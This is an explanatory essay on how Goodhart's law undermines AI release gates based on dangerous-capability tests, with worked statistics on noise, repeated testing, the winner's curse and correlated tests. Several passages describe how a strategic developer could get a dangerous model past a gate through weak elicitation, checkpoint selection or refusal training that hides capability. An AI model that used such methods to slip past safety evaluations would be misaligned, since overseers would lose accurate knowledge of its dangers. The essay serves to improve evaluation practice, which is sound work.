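# Goodhart's law and AI release decisions that depend on dangerous-capability tests

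## What is an evaluation gate, and what are the four forms of Goodhart's law?

An evaluation gate is a rule that makes the release of an AI model, or its release without extra safeguards, depend on the results of dangerous-capability tests. These tests measure whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, even if it normally wouldn't. Examples include helping a novice make a biological weapon and breaking into well-defended computer networks on its own. Goodhart's law, a principle from economics, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once decisions depend on it, so the law applies directly to evaluation gates. It is less obvious how the measure becomes less reliable and whether anyone has to cheat for that to happen.

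Companies have mostly written these rules for themselves. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, surveyed twelve companies' published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies contain capability thresholds, and nine contain conditions for halting a planned release. California's Senate Bill 53 also requires large developers to publish how they define and assess capability thresholds, and signatories of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable tiers of risk.

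### From threat model to release decision

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) clearly shows the parts of a gate. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, was still the newest version at the end of July on Google DeepMind's web page for the document, *The Frontier Safety Framework*. Google followed the same order of work in October in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), where the chapter on biological and related weapons starts with threat modelling, then covers capability assessment and outside testing, and ends with a conclusion.

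A threat model is an account of how an AI model could contribute to a disaster. Google's staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could contribute to severe harm, then the smallest set of capabilities it would need to do so in one of those ways, which the company calls a Critical Capability Level. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model is at the level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help, compared with a world without generative AI, to add expected harm on a severe scale. Version 3.1 introduced a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe.

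Nobody can measure such a thing directly, so evaluators build tests that stand in for it. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes three ways developers commonly do this. They may compare a new model's scores on biology benchmarks with those of an older model that they already judged safe to release. They may test for a skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as equipping novices to carry out laboratory protocols. Or they may simulate a large part of the threat by having novices attempt a version of the core steps, with and without access to the model, and measuring how much the model raises their success rate. The simulation is much closer to the real danger than the benchmark is, but it takes far more time and expert labour. In every case the score is a proxy, a quantity measured in place of the one that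 matters.

The threshold is the level of measured capability at or above which release is blocked or requires more safeguards. Google defines its Critical Capability Level in words rather than by a test score. It also sets a lower "alert threshold", which may draw on test results, expert assessments and other information, and which a model should reach before the Critical Capability Level. The gap between the two is the safety buffer, which must be wide enough to cover any capability models gain before Google's next full assessment.

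A score also depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and effort that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. A model that fails a hacking task with one attempt and no tools may succeed with a code editor and fifty attempts, and only the second result is a good guide to what an attacker could get from it. Google therefore aims to test with suitable scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) and enough computing power to resemble the systems that other people will build. The company acknowledges that outsiders may put significantly more effort into eliciting a capability than its own assessors do, and gives this as a reason to make its tests conservative.

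The gatekeeper is whoever sets the threshold and acts on the assessment's result. Under Google's framework the developer is its own gatekeeper, though a regulator or an outside auditor could do this instead. If the assessment shows a model below all the critical levels, Google deems its risk acceptable for further development and deployment. If the model has reached a critical level for misuse, external release requires mitigations (changes to the model or its surroundings meant to reduce danger, such as refusal training or monitoring), a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable), and approval from an internal governance body. That body may consider whether a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards is already publicly available.

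OpenAI used a gate of this kind in the second half of 2026. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out Critical capability in an upcoming model, Astra. Later that month, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, many Astra-related workloads were paused until they could meet a stricter security standard, and OpenAI was rewriting the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that, given suitable tools and access, Astra could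 find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them in many well-defended systems, without a human directing each step.

A verdict like this often affects how a model is released without blocking the release. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that it also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The same day it opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber, rated High, to every customer in the same access tier. The difference was partly in timing, since OpenAI planned to extend GPT-6 Cyber to all approved customers in that tier within weeks.

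"Cannot rule out" is a common result. The commentator thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, also reports it for various thresholds in Google's assessment of that model. But the simplest gate, and the easiest to reason about, has only two results, pass and fail. A model passes if its danger score is below the threshold. A false pass occurs when a model passes but its true capability is at or above the threshold, and a false alarm occurs when a model fails but its true capability is below it.

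A gate is fixed if the gatekeeper settles its tasks, scoring and threshold before anyone tests the model. Real gates are fixed to varying degrees. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, which are easier to fix in advance, whereas Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds for their flexibility. Google is somewhere in between. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges that it is still far from the critical level and that its risks are acceptable, Google may update the alert threshold as part of its response. There may be good reasons to do so, but the alert threshold is not fixed, because it can change after a model has reached it.

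Fixing the gate in advance prevents anyone from changing the standard after seeing the result. The drawback is that everyone who knows the test also knows beforehand what a model must do, or fail to do, to pass. The amount of elicitation is usually not fixed, even when the rest of the gate is. Two teams can therefore use the same tasks, scoring and threshold but get different results because one tried harder to draw out the model's capabilities.

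### Goodhart's remark and a formal model of it

Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, made his observation in a 1975 paper on British monetary management. Central bankers had found fairly stable statistical relationships between the quantity of money and things such as incomes and interest rates, and they hoped to use these relationships to steer the economy. Goodhart argued that the relationships would break down when used this way. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his claim that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

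Manheim and Garrabrant complain that people have since applied the remark so broadly that its meaning may have become ambiguous. They define a Goodhart effect more narrowly, as one that occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They then build a small model to explain how this can happen.

The model has a set S of possible states of the world and a regulator who cares about a goal G, which assigns a number G(s) to each state s. The regulator cannot observe G and has to act on a metric M(s) instead. So the regulator chooses a line c and permits only the states for which

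M(s) ≥ c.

This rule needs only names for its parts and a change of sign to describe an evaluation gate. Manheim and Garrabrant were writing about metrics in general, and they chose the rule for simplicity, as one form of selection pressure among several.

Their regulator wants M to be high, but a dangerous-capability test gives high scores to the models that worry the gatekeeper, so we reverse the signs here. Let D be a model's true danger, T its danger score, and t the threshold. The gatekeeper's goal is safety, so G = −D. The metric is a "safety score", M = −T, and the line is c = −t.

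| In the model | At an evaluation gate |
|---|---|
| State s | A candidate AI model, with its safeguards and surroundings |
| Goal G | Safety: minus the true danger, −D |
| Metric M | Safety score: minus the danger score, −T |
| Line c | Minus the threshold, −t |
| Permitted states | Models that pass |
| Regulator | Gatekeeper |

Suppose the threshold is a danger score of 60. A model that scores 45 has a safety score of −45, which is greater than −60, so it passes. A model that scores 70 has a safety score of −70 and fails. (A score of exactly 60 passes under M ≥ c but fails under the usual wording of a gate, though this difference rarely matters.) People normally use Goodhart's law as a warning about results that look too good. At a gate, a good result is one that makes the model look harmless, so the low danger scores are the ones to distrust.

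Some measures already fall as capability rises. On 1 December 2026, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), an article in the Greek press, covered an OpenAI proposal for shared limits on superintelligent systems. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards suffice whenever a model is about to exceed a set level of capability. OpenAI favours basing those levels on perplexity, in combination with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, and is lower when the prediction is better. A gate built on perplexity alone would therefore pass models with high perplexity, so M could be the perplexity itself.

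An evaluation gate selects among models even when a company brings it a single finished one, because the pool includes every model that comes to the gate or could have come, including earlier checkpoints and abandoned versions. The models that pass are not a representative sample of that pool, since they are the ones that scored low on the dangerous-capability tests. Passing by one point counts as much as passing by forty, so anyone who wants to get a model through has to move its score only as far as the threshold, whereas a search for the highest possible safety score would keep favoring further improvement.

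### The four variants

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law, following an earlier classification by Garrabrant. An invented case can illustrate all four. A test of how much a model can help with biological weapons has a threshold of 60. A model whose true capability corresponds to a score of 65 scores 55 and passes. Each variant is a different way this could happen.

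In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, the metric equals the goal plus random noise, M = G + noise, so anyone who selects for a high M also selects for favourable noise. The pupil with the best mark in the class is probably a good pupil who also had a good day, and will probably do a little worse next time. An evaluation gate selects for low scores, so the models that pass include some that scored low by chance, because the testers drew questions that did not suit them or ran too few attempts. A dangerous model could lose ten points this way and pass. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as the most fundamental of the four, and as unavoidable, because it affects every inexact measure.

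In the extremal variant, a proxy works well under familiar conditions and badly outside them. Selecting on the metric pushes towards unusual states, where its relationship to the goal may no longer hold, either because that relationship was only an approximation that was good enough within the observed range, or because a different process governs the new range. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges, which may read too low in winds stronger than their design allows, so that the reading stops being a guide to the damage. In the invented case, the test may consist of questions about laboratory technique, and its scores may have tracked real usefulness among models that answered from memory. The new model remembers less but looks things up and checks its own work, so its score of 55 does not indicate the same usefulness as a 55 from an earlier model.

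Perplexity has a weakness of this sort. According to InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity cannot capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. If a perplexity limit is calibrated on models that answer immediately, a model that reasons step by step could pass because it predicts text no better than they do, even though it solves much harder problems.

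Both of these effects require only selection, without anyone changing the model to alter its score. The causal variant requires the regulator to intervene in the system in a way that changes the metric without going through the goal, or otherwise disturbs the connection between them. A parent makes this mistake by giving a feverish child a drug that lowers the temperature, then treating the lower reading as evidence that the infection has gone. At the gate, a model might first score 65, then score 55 after the developer trains it to refuse questions like those in the test. The knowledge is still in the model, and a user can get at it by rewording the request. Manheim and Garrabrant divide the causal variant further according to where in the causal chain the intervention falls.

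In the adversarial variant, the behaviour of another agent, whose goals differ from the regulator's, breaks the relationship. The usual example is a story from colonial India, probably embellished, in which the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed cobras. In that story the regulator's own reward created the problem, but an agent may also act without any reward from the regulator, simply because it knows which metric the regulator will use. At the gate, a developer that answers to an outside regulator wants to sell its model and knows the threshold, so it chooses weak prompts for the test and stops when the score is 55.

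Manheim and Garrabrant formalise the case without a reward. The regulator's metric is M = G + X, where G is the regulator's goal and X is an error. The agent has its own goal, H, and sees the metric before acting. It then favours candidates for which the product H · X is high. If X averages zero, this product has no correlation with H over the full set of states. But the regulator then selects for high M, and so for high X, and among candidates with high X the product rises with H. The regulator's choice therefore serves the agent's goal. At the gate, X is the amount by which the test understates a model's danger, and H is commercial value. A developer with a dozen checkpoints could put forward the valuable ones whose danger the test happens to understate, without falsifying a score or altering a model.

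The adversarial variant works through the other three, since an agent can exploit noise, steer towards regions where the proxy is weak, or intervene on the metric. The adversary also biases the errors towards a pass. Random noise raises some danger scores and lowers others, and an honest mistake about causes can produce a false alarm as easily as a false pass. But an agent who wants a pass will look for errors that lower the score and leave them in place.

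### Honest and strategic developers

The score is 55 in all these stories, so a gatekeeper who saw only the score could not tell them apart. They differ in what caused the error and whether anybody wanted it. An honest developer is one that wants the test to reveal the true danger and would hold back a model it knew to be over the threshold. A strategic developer wants its model to pass however dangerous it is, and acts to make that happen.

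Honesty here refers only to a developer's aims, so an honest developer can still write a bad test, elicit the model's capabilities poorly, or misread its own results. A strategic developer can lower its score without lying. Most tests leave some choices open, such as how many attempts to allow, which tools to provide, and which checkpoint to submit, and for each one the developer can choose a defensible option that lowers the score.

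These are the two ends of a range, and actual companies probably sit somewhere between them. One reason is commercial pressure. According to InfoCom, OpenAI says that suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it argues that common standards would spare cautious companies this. A developer under such pressure may sincerely want to know the truth and still investigate a surprising fail more thoroughly than a surprising pass. Another reason is that people within a company differ. Its evaluators may be fully honest while a product team with a launch date is not, which is presumably why the Frontier Model Forum lists separating the duties of assessment and development teams among the ways to increase objectivity.

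Selection happens at every gate, whatever the developer wants, so regressional and extremal effects can occur even when the developer is honest. Causal effects require an intervention, and an honest developer has good reason to intervene, because making a model less dangerous means changing it. Adversarial effects require an agent whose goals differ from the gatekeeper's, and when a company sets and runs its own gate, it is debatable who that agent would be.

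## How do noisy tests let dangerous models through when nobody is cheating?

Random error in a test is enough to cause regressional effects, in which a gate selects for lucky scores. With a few assumptions, we can work out how many dangerous models get through this way when the developer is honest and nobody alters the model between the test and the release.

### A worked example

Suppose the models that reach a gate have true capabilities D that follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. The standard deviation measures spread, and about two thirds of the models lie within 10 points of the mean. The test adds an error E, which is also normal, averages zero, has a standard deviation of 10 and has nothing to do with the model's capability. The score is then

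T = D + E.

A model passes if it scores below 50, and it is dangerous if its true capability is 50 or more. About 84% of the models in this pool are dangerous.

The scores are more spread out than the capabilities. Variances (squared standard deviations) of independent quantities add, so the variance of the scores is 10² + 10² = 200, and their standard deviation is √200, or about 14.1. The threshold is 10 points below the mean, which is 10/14.1 = 0.71 standard deviations. A normally distributed quantity falls at least that far below its mean about 24% of the time, so about 24% of the models pass.

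The models that pass are those that score more than 0.71 standard deviations below the mean of 60. In a normal distribution, scores more than z standard deviations below the mean are on average φ(z)/Φ(−z) standard deviations below it, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. For z = 0.71, this is 0.311/0.240 = 1.30 standard deviations, or 18.3 points, so the average passing score is 60 − 18.3, or about 42.

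Only part of that 18.3-point gap is real. The real share is the share of the variance in scores that comes from capability:

k = (variance of D) / (variance of D + variance of E) = 100/200 = 0.5.

The other half is luck, so the average true capability of the passing models is 60 − 0.5 × 18.3, or about 51. Their test scores average about eight points below the line, but their true capability averages about one point above it.

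For a single model that scores s, the same formula gives 60 + 0.5(s − 60) as the best estimate of its true capability. A model that just passes with a score of 49 probably has a true capability closer to 54 or 55. Its score would have to be as low as 40 for the best estimate to be 50.

The gate still does some good. It passes 240 of 1,000 models, 132 of them dangerous, so the dangerous share falls from 84% in the pool to 55% among the models that pass. It also blocks 51 safe models. Its performance depends on how noisy the test is and which models are tested.

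| Mean capability in the pool | Standard deviation of the test error | Share that pass | Average score of those that pass | Their average true capability | Share of them that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 19% | 44 | 47 | 33% |
| 60 | 10 | 24% | 42 | 51 | 55% |
| 60 | 20 | 33% | 35 | 55 | 71% |
| 40 | 10 | 76% | 34 | 37 | 7% |
| 70 | 10 | 8% | 44 | 57 | 82% |

The first three rows differ only in how noisy the test is. A noisier test passes more models, and the models that pass have lower scores and higher true capability. Anyone who judged the tests by those scores would wrongly conclude that the noisiest test had passed the safest models.

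The rows with a test error of 10 differ only in the pool of models being tested. Statisticians call this the prior, meaning what one would believe about a model before testing it. A pass is almost always right when most models in the pool are well below the line, but when most are above it, most of the models that pass the same test at the same threshold are dangerous. If each generation of models is more capable than the last, a pass on an unchanged test becomes weaker evidence of safety each year, even if the test stays just as accurate.

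There is some dispute about whether this counts as Goodhart's law. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to the classification that Manheim and Garrabrant later expanded, points out that the statistical relationship between the proxy and the goal still holds among the selected cases. In the worked example, T = D + E holds for the models that pass as well as for those that fail. The reply suggests either dropping the regressional form from the list or widening the definition to cover any failure that comes from optimising an imperfect proxy. The mistake is to take a passing score at face value. A gatekeeper who knew the prior and the noise could correct every score with the formula above, but real gatekeepers have to estimate both. The formula also assumes a normal distribution, and such a simple correction can fail when errors are heavier-tailed, meaning that very large ones are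 less rare.

### Weak elicitation pushes every score the same way

Weak elicitation also makes scores too low, but it does so systematically. Suppose the testers' prompts and tools are poor enough to lower every model's score by ten points, on top of the random error. Half of the models now pass, and the average true capability of those that pass is 54.

Repeating the test removes random error but does not correct weak elicitation, so it only measures more precisely what the models can do with poor prompts. If the testers in this example ran the test enough times to remove the random error, half of the models would still pass, because every model with a true capability below 60 would score below 50. Of those that passed, 68% would be dangerous.

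The scoring rule, the threat model and the way testers sample their prompts can, like elicitation, change a score while the model stays the same (Kaur, 2026, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*).

Testers who want the truth can still fail to draw out everything a model can do, often for good reasons. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment in which 50 biology experts and 50 students did written tasks covering the stages of making a biological threat. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. OpenAI trained the participants to get good answers from the model and gave the experts a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. But its security rules kept the model from using tools such as browsing and limited participants to five hours. OpenAI listed both as limitations and acknowledged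 that tools could make the model noticeably more useful. The time limit probably mattered less, since only two of the 100 participants failed to finish.

It is sometimes unclear whether weak elicitation is an error at all. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 people with little laboratory experience into a real laboratory for eight weeks and gave about half of them access to the leading language models of the time. The participants got useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but struggled to get correct DNA sequences and reagents for molecular cloning. If the threat is a novice working alone, clumsy prompting is part of what the test should measure. It becomes an error when a gatekeeper treats the result as a limit on what practised users could get from the same models. (A developer could also elicit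 weakly on purpose, which would be an adversarial effect.)

### Repeated attempts and the winner's curse

In the worked example each model gets one test. Consider a model with a true capability of 62.8, which is well over the line. It passes only if the random error takes at least 12.8 points off its score, and the chance of that is 10%. If the developer tests it five times, with independent errors, and releases it after any pass, the chance of a false pass is

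1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41.

After 22 attempts it is about 90%.

Suppose a model unexpectedly fails a test. An engineer looks for a fault in the test software, finds one, fixes it and runs the test again. Later the team tests a newer checkpoint, or the same one with a different system prompt. Each step is reasonable and requires no bad intent. But if the team scrutinizes surprising passes less than surprising fails, it will tend to stop testing at the first pass, and the repeated runs will have made a pass by chance more likely.

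The same five runs could have made the gate much safer if the developer had averaged the scores. The average of five independent scores has an error of 10/√5, or about 4.5 points, which cuts the model's chance of passing from 10% to about 0.2%. Acting on the lowest score instead raises that chance to 41%. Both figures assume independent errors. If all five runs use the same questions, and those questions happen not to suit the model, part of the error is the same in every run, so retrying adds less risk and averaging removes less.

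Choosing among several models has much the same effect as retesting one. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies the idea to public rankings of language models. Among models with the same average performance, scores near the top of a ranking tend to be too high and those near the bottom too low. In a release decision based on a dangerous-capability test, low scores are the favourable ones, so the model that looks safest is the one whose danger the test is most likely to have understated.

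Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the size of the curse. When somebody picks the best-scoring of several candidates, its advantage over the others' average is overstated by about

(1 − k) × σ × κ,

where k is the real share of the variance, as before, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and κ is how far the best of that many random draws usually lies from the mean. For four candidates κ is 1.03, and for sixteen it is 1.77. At the gate in the worked example, the lowest-scoring of four models would look about 7 points safer than it is, and the lowest of sixteen about 13. Checkpoints from a single training run may hardly differ in true capability. Then k is close to zero, nearly all of the apparent advantage is luck, and the overstatement rises to about 10 and 18 points.

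Hu and Tang also measured the effect. They had Qwen language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school mathematics problems, and kept any rewrite that scored better on a small set of test items. They then compared the final scores with accuracy on 600 items not used in the selection. The scores were 13 to 20 points too high when the small set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points too high when it had 256. They measured ordinary task performance, so the sizes may differ for dangerous-capability tests, but the cause is the same reuse of a noisy score.

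*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) simulates a situation closer to a release decision. A company wants to replace its current model with an updated one and will tolerate a small loss of quality, up to 0.02 on the scoring scale. Every candidate in the simulation has a true loss of 0.0205, just over the limit, so every release is a mistake. Each candidate takes a test of 2,048 examples that passes an unacceptable candidate at most 5% of the time. If the company tests 100 candidates and releases any that passes, it releases an unacceptable one in 97.5% of trials. When Zhang and colleagues corrected for the number of candidates by dividing the permitted 5% error among them, the figure fell to 3.0%.

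The 97.5% figure is close to a worst case because none of the candidates was acceptable and their errors were independent. Neighbouring checkpoints would share some errors, and a real pool might contain safe models. But the test was sound in every trial, and the failure came entirely from the rule that any pass was enough.

### "No harm detected" and "shown to be safe enough"

A gatekeeper can allow for a test's noise by releasing a model unless the test clearly shows harm, or by releasing it only if the test clearly shows that the harm is within the limit. Zhang and colleagues show how much these similar-sounding rules differ.

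Write D̂ for the measured change in quality, ε for the loss the company will tolerate, σ for the standard deviation of the measurement error, and z for 1.645, the number of standard deviations that a normal error exceeds only 5% of the time. The rules are

no harm detected: release if D̂ + zσ ≥ −ε

shown to be safe enough: release if D̂ − zσ ≥ −ε.

In their example, an update lowers true quality by 0.20, four times the tolerated loss of 0.05, and σ is 0.10. Under "no harm detected", the company releases the update if the measured change is above −0.05 − 0.1645 = −0.2145. The true change of −0.20 is above that threshold, so the company releases the update with a probability of 0.558. Under "shown to be safe enough", the measured change must be at least +0.1145. That would take an upward error of more than three standard deviations, which has a probability of 0.00083.

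A noisier test makes the "no harm detected" rule easier to pass, because the rule blocks a release only when there is clear evidence of harm, and such evidence is hard to get from a noisy test. In this example, the true loss exceeds the limit by 0.15, so the release probability is Φ(1.645 − 0.15/σ). The harmful update is released 9% of the time when σ is 0.05, 56% when it is 0.10, and 81% when it is 0.20, and the probability approaches 95% as σ grows further. Under the "shown to be safe enough" rule, the probability is Φ(−1.645 − 0.15/σ), which stays below 5% however noisy the test is.

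Suppose a model gets a danger score T on a test with error σ, where higher scores mean more danger. Under a "no harm detected" rule, the model passes if T − 1.645σ is below the threshold t. Under a "shown to be safe enough" rule, it passes only if T + 1.645σ is below t. With a threshold of 50 and a test error of 10, the model needs a score below about 66 to pass the first rule and below about 34 to pass the second.

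Testing for many harms at once widens the difference between "no harm detected" and "shown to be safe enough". Researchers who make many comparisons usually demand stronger evidence for each one, so that they don't mistake chance for a real effect. One common method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of comparisons. This is cautious in science, but it makes a release test that looks for harm less cautious, because each harm then needs stronger evidence before it can stop a release. Zhang and colleagues simulated updates with 32 areas of performance, one of them slightly over the limit. With such a correction, "no harm detected" let the harmful update through in 99.7% of trials, while an exact version of "shown to be safe enough" let it through in 2.6%. The second rule needs no correction for the number of areas, since the update has to pass in all of them.

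A dispute of this kind followed OpenAI's GPT-4 experiment. On a ten-point scale of accuracy, access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift. Walsh (2024) reports in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that critics mainly objected to a correction in the analysis that changed what counted as significant. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued that the research gave plenty of reason for concern and did not support the reassuring press coverage. OpenAI was more careful than the coverage, writing that the sample was large enough to detect only very large effects and warning against relying on statistical significance alone.

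The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is a more recent example. Four of the 77 participants with language models completed the core steps for producing a virus (5.2%), against five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference was not significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The data were therefore compatible with models cutting success by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that so few completions left the study with little statistical power. When they pooled all five laboratory tasks, their best estimate was that models raised success by a factor of about 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

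Whether this result shows safety depends on how large an effect researchers decide would be a concern. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, and that studies of this kind should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science. They recommend choosing the smallest concerning effect in advance, such as a fivefold increase, and recruiting enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. If the result is not significant, researchers should then run an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within limits set beforehand. The trial by Hong and colleagues would be reassuring about mid-2025 models if the limit were fivefold, because the top of its range is 2.62, but inconclusive if the limit were twofold, even though "no significant difference" accurately describes the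 trial in both cases.

A test with no harmful results can also be weak evidence of safety. Kaur compares a model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts with one that does so half as often. If testers try 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, and see nothing harmful, the odds that they have the worse model fall only to 0.77 of what they were. Someone who started at even odds would still put the chance at 43%. The same result is much stronger evidence when harm is more common. If the rates are one in 100 and one in 200, the odds fall by a factor of about 14. But for a harm rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000 prompts, even 100,000 independent prompts without a harmful output would not halve the odds. Kaur says current evidence doesn't rule out weapons risks that rare, but doesn't claim that any particular one is.

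### Tests that make the same mistakes

Developers rarely rely on a single test, and requiring a model to pass several should make false passes rare if the tests err independently. In *The Price of Correlated Tests*, Pollanen (2026) calculates the effect of correlated errors.

His main example has 1,000 unacceptable models for every 10 acceptable ones. Each test passes an unacceptable model 30% of the time and fails an acceptable one 5% of the time, and a model must pass every test. The target is 99% reliability, which means a model that passes them all has a 99% chance of being acceptable. Eight tests are enough if they are independent. An unacceptable model passes all eight with probability 0.3⁸, so on average 0.07 of the 1,000 get through. An acceptable one passes with probability 0.95⁸, so on average 6.6 of the 10 get through. Acceptable models therefore make up 6.6 of the 6.7 that get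 through, or 99%.

To represent tests that tend to make the same mistakes, Pollanen gives each model a hidden quantity that affects all of its results. For an unacceptable model, this quantity is how hard its flaw is for the whole set of tests to detect. If such a model passes the first few tests, its flaw is probably hard to detect, so the model will probably pass the next test too, and each extra test adds less protection.

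| Correlation between tests | Tests needed for 99% reliability | Share of good models that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the exact share of good models that survive is 9.7%. Adding tests restores reliability, but gives good models more chances to fail. This correlation is between underlying results among models of the same kind, either all acceptable or all unacceptable. A developer can't get it directly from a table of benchmark scores, because good models do well on everything and poor models do badly, which makes tests look related whether or not they share mistakes.

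Pollanen also works through a release decision. A team has 500 checkpoints and estimates from experience that about 2% of them, or ten, meet its standard. It has 12 tests with the same error rates as before and assumes a correlation of 0.2. If it requires a checkpoint to pass all 12, 62% of the good checkpoints survive, an average of 0.4 bad ones get through, and reliability is 93.7%. The team cannot reach the 99% target. If it lets a checkpoint fail one test, it keeps 86% of the good ones, but reliability falls to 79.2%. If the true correlation is 0.4, the strict rule lets through an average of 4.3 bad checkpoints, more than ten times as many as the team expected, and reliability is only 61.6%. Pollanen advises measuring how strongly the tests' errors are correlated before deciding whether to add more tests.

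Dangerous-capability tests can all be wrong for the same reason. If one team runs all of a developer's tests with the same scaffolding, a weakness in the scaffolding will lower every score, so twelve low scores would be little better evidence of safety than one.

Pollanen's figures, like those of Zhang and colleagues, come from calculations and simulations about model release in general. Neither paper includes measurements of a frontier developer's gate, and a pool with 100 bad models for every good one may be nothing like the few finished models that such a developer tests in a year. The papers show how quickly a gate can fail under stated conditions, but they don't address how often real gates meet those conditions.

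### The statistical remedies and their cost

The standard remedies all separate the search for a model from the test that decides its release. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a developer compare as many candidates as it likes on development data, choose one, freeze it, and then test it once on data that played no part in the choice. If the model fails, the developer keeps the old one. A repaired model counts as a new attempt and needs either new data or a schedule of repeated tests whose error rate the developer worked out beforehand.

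A developer that wants to put several candidates through the final test can divide the permitted error among them, as in the simulation with 100 candidates. With five candidates and a total error of 5%, each has to meet a 1% standard. Alternatively, the developer can fix an order in advance, test the candidates one at a time at the full 5%, and stop at the first failure. But a poor candidate early in the order then ends the process before the developer can test better ones.

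Fresh data corrects the average score more reliably than it improves the choice of model. In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias in the reported gain, though a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. The stricter rules they tried for accepting rewritten instructions did not reliably improve results over whole runs.

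These remedies make safe models fail more often. The table below uses the worked example, with 1,000 models, a test error of 10 and one test per model, to compare the plain threshold of 50 with the "shown to be safe enough" rule, which requires a score below about 34 (a safety buffer of about 16 points).

| Mean capability in the pool | Rule | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
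| 60 | Score below 50 | 132 | 51 |
| 60 | Shown to be safe enough | 7 | 134 |
| 40 | Score below 50 | 51 | 132 |
| 40 | Shown to be safe enough | 3 | 521 |

In the more dangerous pool, the strict rule prevents 125 false passes and causes 83 extra false alarms. Anyone who agrees with Vaccaro and colleagues that a false pass is worse than a false alarm should accept that trade. In the safer pool, the rule prevents 48 false passes but causes 389 extra false alarms, about eight for each false pass prevented. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a false pass would be.

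Even under the strict rule, 7 of the 31 models that pass in the more dangerous pool are dangerous. The 5% standard limits how often a dangerous model passes, but the share of released models that are dangerous also depends on the pool. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction about their own guarantee.

When data are scarce, the strict gate can reject an acceptable model every time. In one of their simulations, the updated model was acceptable in all 32 areas. The gate always released it with 2,048 examples in each area, released it 24% of the time with 512, and never released it with 128. They also tried the procedure on small neural networks that read handwritten digits. It rejected all ten proposed updates, including five from further training that had raised average accuracy. Each digit had only 35 to 37 test examples, but about 6,658 were needed just to bring the margin for error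 below the tolerated loss.

Checking the gate's reliability takes even more data. Pollanen describes a way to certify it using models already known to be good or bad, without assuming anything about how the tests are correlated. In his example, with a 99% target and 100 bad models for every good one, the gate must reject all of roughly 221,000 known bad models, far more than any frontier developer will have.

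A more precise test reduces both false passes and false alarms. A safe model with a true capability of 40 passes the strict rule 26% of the time after a single run, but 64% of the time if the developer averages four independent runs. Stronger elicitation can be more efficient than asking more questions. Kaur gives an invented example of a testing campaign that draws out harmful behaviour from 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of safe ones. If that campaign finds nothing, the result is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless answers from a passive benchmark on which the dangerous model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts. This comparison depends on both percentages, because if the campaign also succeeded against 90% of safe models, finding nothing would not help the testers tell which kind of model they had.

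## What happens when a model is unlike those the test was validated on?

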